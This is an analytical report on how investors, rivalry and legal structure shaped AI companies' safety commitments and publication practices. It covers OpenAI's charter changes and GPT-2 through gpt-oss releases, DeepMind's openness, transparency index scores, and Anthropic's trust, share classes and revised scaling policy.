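The same edit removed the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI had kept them in its filings for 2019 to 2023, while it was selling stakes to investors and Microsoft was forecasting a return of $92 billion. Removing them at least made the statement more accurate.

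In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles that does not mention the promise to assist a rival. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) takes this omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That might lead to a pause, but the new principles include no trigger like the Charter's two-year test and do not commit OpenAI to helping anyone else build AGI first. Altman also promised to be open about when and why the principles change, but did not explain this omission.

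Investors had an obvious interest in seeing the clause removed. In 2019 OpenAI told them that it would merge with another project to avoid a race, even if they got nothing. By April 2026 the company was worth around $800 billion, so its shareholders would have had a great deal to lose. But no email or funding term shows that anyone asked for the change, and competition from strong rivals may also have contributed to it.

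Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded to pursue their own idea of safety, was the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help under the clause, but the two companies competed for the same customers. When the American government turned against Anthropic in February 2026 for refusing to lift its limits on military use, OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon.

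## Did funding change what AGI companies published?

Funding changed what OpenAI published, mostly because the company began selling its models after it took investors' money in 2019. DeepMind, by contrast, published most freely while Google fully funded it, and became more secretive years later under the same owner, when it had to compete with ChatGPT.

Publication norms are a laboratory's customary rules about which results, code and models it makes public, and when. A laboratory can publish a paper explaining how a model works and still keep its weights, the numbers it learned in training, private. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it, so releasing them gives away much more than a paper does.

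### How publication affects safety

Outside researchers can check a company's safety claims only if they know how it built and tested a model, or can study the model in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) says that companies have detailed records of how their products fail, but independent researchers mostly have to wait for incidents to reach the press. It also argues that companies have good economic reasons not to publish evidence of harm, because it could put off customers or help someone sue.

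But openness can also help the wrong people. A company can't take back weights it has released, and malicious users can often remove the safeguards. A published method might also help a careless rival catch up, although secrecy won't delay that rival for long if it is already close.

Companies have commercial motives both for publishing their work and for keeping it secret. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that companies release weights to improve their brand, recruit staff and attract developers to build on their models. Papers also help with recruitment, because many scientists want credit for their work. Secrecy protects a technical lead and stops customers from getting the product for free. A company may therefore have both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the same decision, and it will usually prefer to cite the safety reason.

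### DeepMind before and after the sale

DeepMind was secretive before Google bought it, and its website had almost nothing about its research. Its first widely read paper, about a program that learned to play seven Atari games from screen images, appeared in December 2013, about a month before the sale. There is no sign that investors asked for this secrecy, though they had an obvious reason to like it. Hassabis expected to have the field to himself for several years, and publishing might have shortened that time.

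Under Google, DeepMind published a long series of papers, many in leading journals. DeepMind explained how AlphaGo worked in 2016 and released the code for AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, in 2021. These publications brought Google prestige and helped DeepMind hire academics who wanted to keep publishing. They also did Google little commercial harm, since DeepMind had few products for a rival to copy.

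DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which it described in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, also owned Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that was using the program. That November, after many scientists complained, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use.

Strauss and colleagues counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. After adjusting for outside co-authors, they credited 969 papers to Google and DeepMind combined, 64 to OpenAI and 62 to Anthropic. They found some evidence that publication fell across the field between 2023 and 2024. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which they think partly reflects its new job of building Gemini. Their database search could have missed papers, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

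Heikkilä and Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons. New rules allowed it to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Employees told the journalists that DeepMind was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models.

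Delaying publication of a new technique by six months probably does little harm to safety, and might even help by slowing rivals down. Withholding unflattering results is more worrying, because those are the results outside evaluators would most want to see.

### What OpenAI promised about publishing

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Fortune (2015) noted that large companies often shared their AI research but that commercial interests ultimately guided that research. OpenAI said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Because it encouraged publication but did not require it, OpenAI remained free to keep things secret.

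OpenAI was firmer on an early About page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers. It said it would "not keep information private for private benefit", though it expected to develop formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

Sutskever had already explained privately why OpenAI would become less open. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, he emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on the danger of a very sudden rise in machine intelligence. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, a laboratory that published everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough computers. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

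In the same email, which VentureBeat quotes, Sutskever said that sharing everything was still the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes". So even as a nonprofit, OpenAI had a practical reason to share its work.

The email is good evidence that OpenAI did not get the idea of publishing less from investors, because it had none then. But the public, including researchers whom OpenAI was recruiting partly on its openness, did not learn about the email until 2024. OpenAI was more candid in its 2018 Charter, which predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The Charter also said that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important, but it did not mention commercial reasons for secrecy.

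### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on that clause with GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code.

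OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abusive posts in bulk. It quoted the Charter and called the decision an experiment that might prove wrong. It then released larger versions over the next nine months. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.

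| Version | Released in 2019 | Funding news before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March |
| 355 million | May | Microsoft invested $1 billion in July |
| 774 million | August | None |
| 1.5 billion | November | |

Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who worked on language mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. Others in the field considered the decision a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

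*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) lists three uses for the time a staged release is meant to provide: testing for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt. OpenAI gave four outside institutions early access to the larger versions so they could study these problems.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's follow-up report, describes what the company and its partners learned. Staff watched online forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. They found some talk about misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no direct misuse. They could say little about governments and other expert groups, which would hide their work better.

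Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. Because the full version scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to release it. But a team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

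OpenAI also built a program that detected the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but concluded that it was too inaccurate to use alone. If it also misjudged 5% of human writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Two researchers published their own version, partly to prove that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer useful, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could rebuild it. OpenAI released the full version on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

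The delay gave researchers time to study detection and misuse before the full model was available. It's much harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI's staff found little misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Most of the people who wrote the report worked for OpenAI, whose decision they were judging.

### Was GPT-2 withheld to attract investors?

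OpenAI announced its capped-profit company on 11 March 2019, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2019). This was 25 days after it announced GPT-2, but OpenAI had been discussing such a company for more than a year. Headlines about GPT-2 being too dangerous to release may have helped OpenAI raise money, since they made it look like a leader in the field. But no known email or pitch document connects the decision about releasing GPT-2 to the decision to create the company.

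OpenAI published both larger versions of GPT-2 within four months of Microsoft's investment, which is evidence against a simple commercial explanation for withholding them. If OpenAI had been protecting something valuable for investors, it should have kept them secret after the deal. GPT-2 was also too unreliable to be worth much as a product. OpenAI estimated that it wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects.

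In the GPT-2 report, Solaiman and colleagues also warned that laboratories sharing models privately should avoid conflicts of interest in commercial settings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing it if they published something unflattering. OpenAI kept that choice for itself when it released its next model.

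### GPT-3 becomes a product

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive its output. OpenAI kept the weights on computers it controlled.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing its model weights. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that few organisations could afford to run such a large model. The third was that OpenAI could cut off a customer who used the API to harass people or spread disinformation, but could not stop someone who had downloaded the weights from doing the same. It also reviewed each customer's app before allowing it to launch.

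The third reason was serious. In 2024 OpenAI described working with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using its later models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running their own copies. But an API provides both control and revenue, so the choice of an API can't show which mattered more.

The licence to Microsoft is easier to interpret. On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products. OpenAI (2020) announced the same agreement without using the word "exclusive", and assured customers that they could keep using the API. Fear of misuse might explain why OpenAI gave the model only to a trusted partner, but not why it granted an exclusive right, which would shut out equally careful partners. OpenAI was now keeping something private partly for private benefit, which its early About page had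 ruled out.

OpenAI still shared most of the science. Its GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, design and mixture of training data, and other laboratories used this information to build similar models.

### GPT-4 and the return of open weights

OpenAI stopped sharing that kind of information in March 2023, when its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size and design, the computing power OpenAI had used, and how it had assembled the training data. The report cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, although he expected safety to become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly.

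Some of this was consistent with the Charter. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's dangers and what it had done about them, and said it would share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how much to disclose. But in the Charter, OpenAI had given safety and security as its reasons for publishing less, and by 2023 it was openly citing competition as well.

In 2025 competition pushed OpenAI back toward openness. In January DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a powerful open-weight model. According to Fortune (2025), Altman admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. OpenAI announced plans for its own open-weight model at the end of March, in the same week as its $40 billion funding deal with SoftBank. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune that such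 a model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible by training it further in biology and hacking, and judged that it still did not reach the "High" risk level in its safety policy. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept private.

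### Safety, commercial value or rivalry?

Concern about safety best explains OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 at first. OpenAI had predicted that such concerns would lead it to publish less, it looked for evidence of misuse, and it released the model when it found little. Safety explains its later decisions less well. OpenAI was still withholding GPT-3's weights after other organisations released models of about the same size in 2022, when secrecy could no longer do much to prevent misuse.

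Commercial value explains why OpenAI gave away gpt-oss but kept GPT-5. From 2020 onwards, it sold its best models and gave away only weaker ones. But commercial value doesn't explain why OpenAI described how it built GPT-3 and not GPT-4, since it sold both. The main difference by 2023 was that several rich companies were trying to build the same product.

Rivalry also fits DeepMind's history. Google owned the laboratory both during its most open years and when it tightened its publication rules, so a change of funder can't be the cause. Between those periods, ChatGPT appeared and Google put DeepMind in charge of Gemini. After ChatGPT's success, Hassabis told his biographer that "this is wartime". Rivalry gives a company with a lead a reason to hide its methods, but it can also give a company a reason to release something if it is losing users to free models, as OpenAI feared in 2025.

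Investors probably strengthened both pressures at OpenAI, because it needed revenue to justify their money and had more to lose if a competitor copied its work. No investor is known to have told OpenAI or DeepMind to stop publishing. Microsoft's exclusive licence comes closest, but it concerned who could use GPT-3, not what OpenAI could write about it. Sutskever had planned for OpenAI to become more secretive, and it might well have done so even as a nonprofit, but it would have had less reason to keep secrets that did not affect safety.

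### How much do companies disclose now?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of the best-known measure of disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering how each company built, tested and released its main model and how people use it. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers collected information on the other six with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

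| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

OpenAI scored 48 points in 2023 for GPT-4, more than Google or Anthropic, despite that model's secretive technical report (Fortune, 2023). By 2025, OpenAI scored well below both. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and more.

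The average fell so much partly because the method changed. The Stanford institute HAI, which published a summary, points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. It also added companies such as xAI, Musk's AI company, which scored only 14 even though he had criticised OpenAI for its secrecy. But some companies did start disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power and energy it used for training in the 2024 edition but not in 2025.

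A company can earn points for reporting its energy use, so a high score doesn't mean it is safe. The details on testing are more relevant here. Companies usually publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities, but Wan and colleagues found that they often leave out what an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because overlap can inflate a model's results.

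The companies that disclosed the most were also trying to make money. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and the top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. On questions about how they built their models, the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest. Business customers may insist on knowing what went into a model before they rely on it. If so, the need for revenue would encourage openness.

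Researchers could run and alter open-weight models, but they still had to trust the companies about how the models were made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included a full account of the training data. It also found that the four most capable models in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

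## Can a company's legal structure protect safety commitments from investors?

A legal structure can stop investors from voting a safety commitment away. But it can't remove the company's need for money, and it gives little protection if the people it puts in charge change their minds. Investors have very little say in who runs Anthropic, yet in February 2026 Anthropic loosened its best-known safety promise because, it said, its rivals would not stop.

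### Five ways to limit investors' power

A company can combine any of these devices, and Anthropic uses all but the first.

| Device | How it is meant to work | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | A charity appoints the company's directors | State attorneys general | The charity's board, within limits the attorneys general set |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors and a majority of shareholders' votes |
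| Trust that elects directors | People with no financial stake choose some or most of the board | The trustees | Whoever the trust agreement names |
| Non-voting shares | Investors supply money but get no vote | The company and its voting shareholders | Usually the board and the voting shareholders |
| Founder control | Special shares give the founders most of the votes | The founders | Mainly the founders |

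OpenAI relies on nonprofit control, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, doubt that these officials will have the motivation, means or political influence to supervise it well. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

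Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't set the weight of each, and Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or only a fifth. A court would accept their decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a person of sound judgement might approve. This discretion also protects directors who nearly always put profit first.

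Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, as was also the case at Vicarious, which used an older Californian legal form. In an unlisted company, they need at least 2% of the shares to sue. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports a $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic, at which a 2% stake would cost $30 billion. Once a company lists its shares, a stake worth $2 million is enough. Going public could therefore make it much easier for a worried shareholder to sue the directors, but it would not make the case easier to win.

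### Do investors avoid public benefit corporations?

In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) matched Delaware's records of every public benefit corporation registered there by the end of 2024, more than 6,000 in all, with a commercial database of venture deals. Among startups incorporated between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of the public benefit corporations raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of ordinary corporations. This suggests that investors don't see the form as a serious threat to their returns. It is also the opposite of what founders might expect from Aguirre's account of venture funds, which implies that a social goal in a company's charter would make it harder to raise money.

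The gap is smaller in a fairer comparison. When Chen and Mezzanotti left out startups that had converted from another legal form and compared those incorporated in the same year, public benefit corporations were 2.9 percentage points more likely to raise venture money. Their rate was about one and a half times the ordinary rate, rather than twice. Adjusting for industry and location hardly changed the result, but for many companies both were guessed by a language model, which identified the industry correctly 72% of the time in a test.

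One possible explanation is that the most promising startups like the form, and investors accept it to get a share of them. To test this, Chen and Mezzanotti looked at 372 companies that had converted to the form and raised venture capital. Nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when the investors could usually have blocked the change. Some of this pattern may be chance, because startups tend to raise their first round when they are young and have many years afterwards to convert. But almost 12% converted in the same quarter as the investment, about twice the rate in any nearby quarter, which suggests that some investors agreed to the change as part of the deal.

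The other explanation is that some investors share the founders' values. After a venture firm raised a fund with stated social aims, it became 13 percentage points more likely to back a public benefit corporation in a given year. More than 20 states have limited how much public pension funds, which supply a lot of venture capital, can consider social aims when they invest. After a state did this, public benefit corporations' share of venture deals there fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%. Neither change should have mattered if investors backed these companies only because they were better businesses.

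This is fairly good evidence that values play a part, especially the pension restrictions, which venture firms did not choose, but it doesn't rule out selection. The gap was about as large when Chen and Mezzanotti excluded every deal involving a dedicated impact investor, so either ordinary funds have social preferences too or the startups differ in unmeasured ways. Founders who expect to need venture capital may also be more likely to pick a fashionable legal form.

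The finding offers only limited reassurance about safety commitments. Investors may accept the form partly because they give up so little by doing so. Chen and Mezzanotti measured whether companies raised money and how investors fared when they sold, but not whether the companies kept their promises. They note that nothing guarantees that a public benefit corporation will behave differently from an ordinary one. The form has also become easier to abandon, because a company once needed 90% of its shareholders' votes to adopt it or give it up, but since 2020 has needed only a majority.

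### Anthropic's early investors

Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's structure from working there, and they set up their own company as a public benefit corporation in 2021. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI had adapted its original nonprofit step by step as it ran short of money, whereas Anthropic's founders "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted".

Anthropic also began with sympathetic investors. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, led its first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a former Vicarious director, also took part. Neither could cover the company's later costs, just as OpenAI's donors could not cover OpenAI's.

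Anthropic's largest early investment, about $500 million, came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also funded a lot of work on AI risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares.

An investor who cares about safety can go bankrupt, die or need the cash, and the next owner of the shares may not care about safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX's bankruptcy administrators had to raise as much as they could for its customers. They held roughly 8% of Anthropic and sold most of it in 2024 for about $884 million. If the shares had carried votes, the administrators might have had to sell the votes to the highest bidder as well.

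Three foundations, Ford, Omidyar and Nathan Cummings, also bought shares in Anthropic. ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* describes hopes that they would have an "outsized voice", but also says that their stakes were small and came with no special voting or governance rights. Pantry Mate's impact fund had more influence than these foundations, but did not prevent the dismissal of the company's head of sustainability.

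### The trust and the founders' share

Amazon and Google supplied much larger sums, and Anthropic's structure is meant to keep such investors from taking control. On 26 October 2026 the company published its application to sell shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | A share of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
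| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most other matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

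The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. It resembles the board DeepMind's founders asked Google for, on which outsiders would hold the deciding votes. It also improves on DeepMind's ethics board because its trustees are publicly named and can replace directors.

The trust has not always had its majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the LessWrong forum, explains that before the filing the trust could choose four of the seven directors. One of the four resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

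Anthropic writes in its filing that the trust should have expertise in AI safety, among other things, but none of the four trustees made their name in that field. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, was an early trustee but left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

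Anthropic's founders hold a single Class F share that lets them elect the directors the trust does not elect and decide most shareholder votes. Anthropic can't dilute the share by issuing more stock. Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups elected in different years, which makes a sudden takeover harder.

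This is a strong defence against outside investors, but it doesn't protect the mission from the founders. By Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which would be worth roughly $20 billion at the expected valuation. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which should somewhat weaken the temptation to put their own returns ahead of the mission, and they could give away more without losing their votes. But the prospect of personal returns affected OpenAI's founders in 2017, as two of them admitted.

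### What investors can do without votes

Amazon and Google can't elect Anthropic's directors, but they still supply money and computing power. The exhibits to Anthropic's IPO filing show that Amazon's stake is limited to 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A company that has to reach a revenue target has a reason not to delay a model, even if Google never mentions safety.

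Anthropic itself has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing power and other infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at about $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and was bringing in more cash than it spent, so it was much safer financially than Webmind or the early OpenAI. But its leases alone came to more than three times its cash, and it has to keep selling to pay for them, whatever its trustees decide.

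A legal commentary on LexBlog argues that a public benefit corporation offers no defence against "sustained commercial pressure that never triggers a formal checkpoint". It attributes Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, when OpenAI did not visibly resist, to conviction rather than corporate form. This seems largely right, since OpenAI had the more elaborate safeguards. But Anthropic's structure may have helped Amodei act on his conviction. Investors had chosen only one director, so he could risk losing important customers with little fear that investors would replace him, as venture investors often do with founders.

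Shareholders may expect a lower price in return for giving up this power. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some will pay less for Anthropic's stock because the company must consider the public benefit. If so, Anthropic will raise a little less money from each new share it sells.

### How Anthropic revised its safety policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six days before it announced an investment of up to $4 billion from Amazon. OpenAI's Charter had also come out shortly before a large investment. Anthropic's policy set out levels of danger and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic would pause if a model's abilities outpaced those safeguards. This was a real safety commitment because it could stop the company from building its main product.

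The company revised the policy several times. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the range of insiders its theft protections had to stop.

The largest change came in February 2026. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Fried and Reiter, Anthropic had previously paused work on a model that might be dangerous, but would no longer do so if a competitor had released one as good or better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone while rivals carried on. The company also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, which give outsiders more information but don't halt development.

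Kaplan's reason is serious, because the public may be no safer if a careful company pauses and a careless one takes its place. But the danger of a race was already well known when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and a commitment that applies only when no rival has caught up will rarely apply in a race this close. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic takes the same view of slowing down in general, and will do most of it only if the whole industry does.

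The change came 12 days after Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round, as Aguirre's account would predict, but no known document shows an investor asking for the change. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms the same week, so its leaders were willing to give up some revenue for their principles.

No part of Anthropic's legal structure prevented the policy revision or was designed to. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so the trustees could not veto a change themselves. The directors they had chosen could have objected, but there is no public record of how the board voted. At OpenAI, by contrast, the attorneys general can cite a written agreement about safety.

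### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Critics usually expect people like Anthropic's trustees to give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter warn that they might also go too far in defending the mission, which could harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and answer to nobody else. Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

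To complete its purchase of Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to give the ice cream maker an independent board of 11 directors. Unilever chose two, and the other nine picked their own colleagues and successors. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

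Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disputes private for about two decades. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the Israeli company that made and sold its ice cream, because the board objected to sales in the territories Israel had occupied since 1967. Israeli law barred the licensee from ending sales only in those territories. The Ben & Jerry's chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, added a line to the announcement promising to stay in Israel under another arrangement, and the board publicly disowned it.

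At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their investments in Unilever. The company's market value fell by almost $10 billion within days, but the boycott can't explain the whole fall because Unilever had also published disappointing results. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the rights it needed to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream permanently, including in the disputed territories. The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, settled, and then sued again. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

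Fried and Reiter think much the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023, when directors dismissed Altman and then lost their own seats. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Gioino notes that when Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to start their own companies, neither company adopted such a structure. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

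### Were the guardians too strong or too weak?

The best reply is that the directors meant to protect each company's commitments failed because they had too little power. Unilever could give away Ben & Jerry's Israeli business because it controlled operations. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but Microsoft could offer his staff jobs and computers. If so, the remedy might be a narrower power that directors can use, such as the right to halt the release of a model. They would not have to run the company or replace its leader, and staff would have less reason to leave over one delayed product.

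Fried and Reiter also judge Ben & Jerry's mainly by its worst episode. The company's board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory, a closure that would have badly hurt the local economy. The company was still giving about $5 million a year to its foundation in 2025, long after its ten-year obligation to donate had ended. Plum Organics, which had no such board, quietly gave up its social certification a few years after Campbell bought it. Ben & Jerry's two decades of partial success, even followed by an expensive quarrel, may be a better outcome than Plum's, at least for the mission.

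OpenAI is also a doubtful second example, because the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal found that product safety concerns had not caused it. The only clear example is therefore an ice cream company. Wrongly delaying an AI model costs investors money, but a guardian who stops a dangerous model could prevent far greater harm to other people. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might benefit society and say they don't know whether OpenAI's are desirable.

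Their strongest remaining point is that guardians at one company achieve little if a rival builds what they refuse to build. This limits what any company's structure can do, and only industry-wide rules would solve this problem.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because it has a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of investors remove the trustees. Fried expects this to make the trustees cautious enough to back off if investors strongly object, which might have avoided the quarrel at Ben & Jerry's. But trustees who back off in this way give little protection against investors, and Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes it more likely that trustees will do too little.

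The October filing seems to have moved much of this power to Anthropic's founders and employees. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Both groups know far more about the technology than a pension fund's managers do, and many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. But they also own shares, so they would still become richer if the company put growth first.

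## Was the cause investors, or rivals, employees and founders?

Investors can't be the whole explanation, because companies with very different owners weakened similar promises at about the same time. A foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, a trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, Google owns DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that all four companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all four had also once banned military uses and gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026.

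The companies changed in similar ways, which suggests a shared cause. Competition is the obvious candidate, but the companies are also linked by investments and shared customers. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their shared customers include the Pentagon, whose demands may explain the military reversals better than investors or rivals do.

### What each explanation predicts

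| Explanation | When promises should weaken | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Around funding rounds and sales | The same weakening at a company that needs no outside money |
| Competition | After a rival pulls ahead | A company that falls behind and keeps its promise |
| Cost of computing power | When research needs much bigger computers | Weakening at a laboratory with plenty of chips |
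| Employees' shares | When a promise threatens the value of those shares | Staff who own shares defending the promise |
| Founders' ambition | When a promise would cost the founder the lead | A founder in full control who gives up the lead |
| Sincere change of view | After new evidence or a new argument | Changes that always suit the company's sales |

Several of these causes can operate together. OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with Google, so they needed far more chips and therefore investors, who later asked for ordinary shares. Removing any one of these causes might have changed the outcome, so neither investors nor ambition deserves all the blame. Looking for companies where one of the causes was missing is more useful than blaming a single cause.

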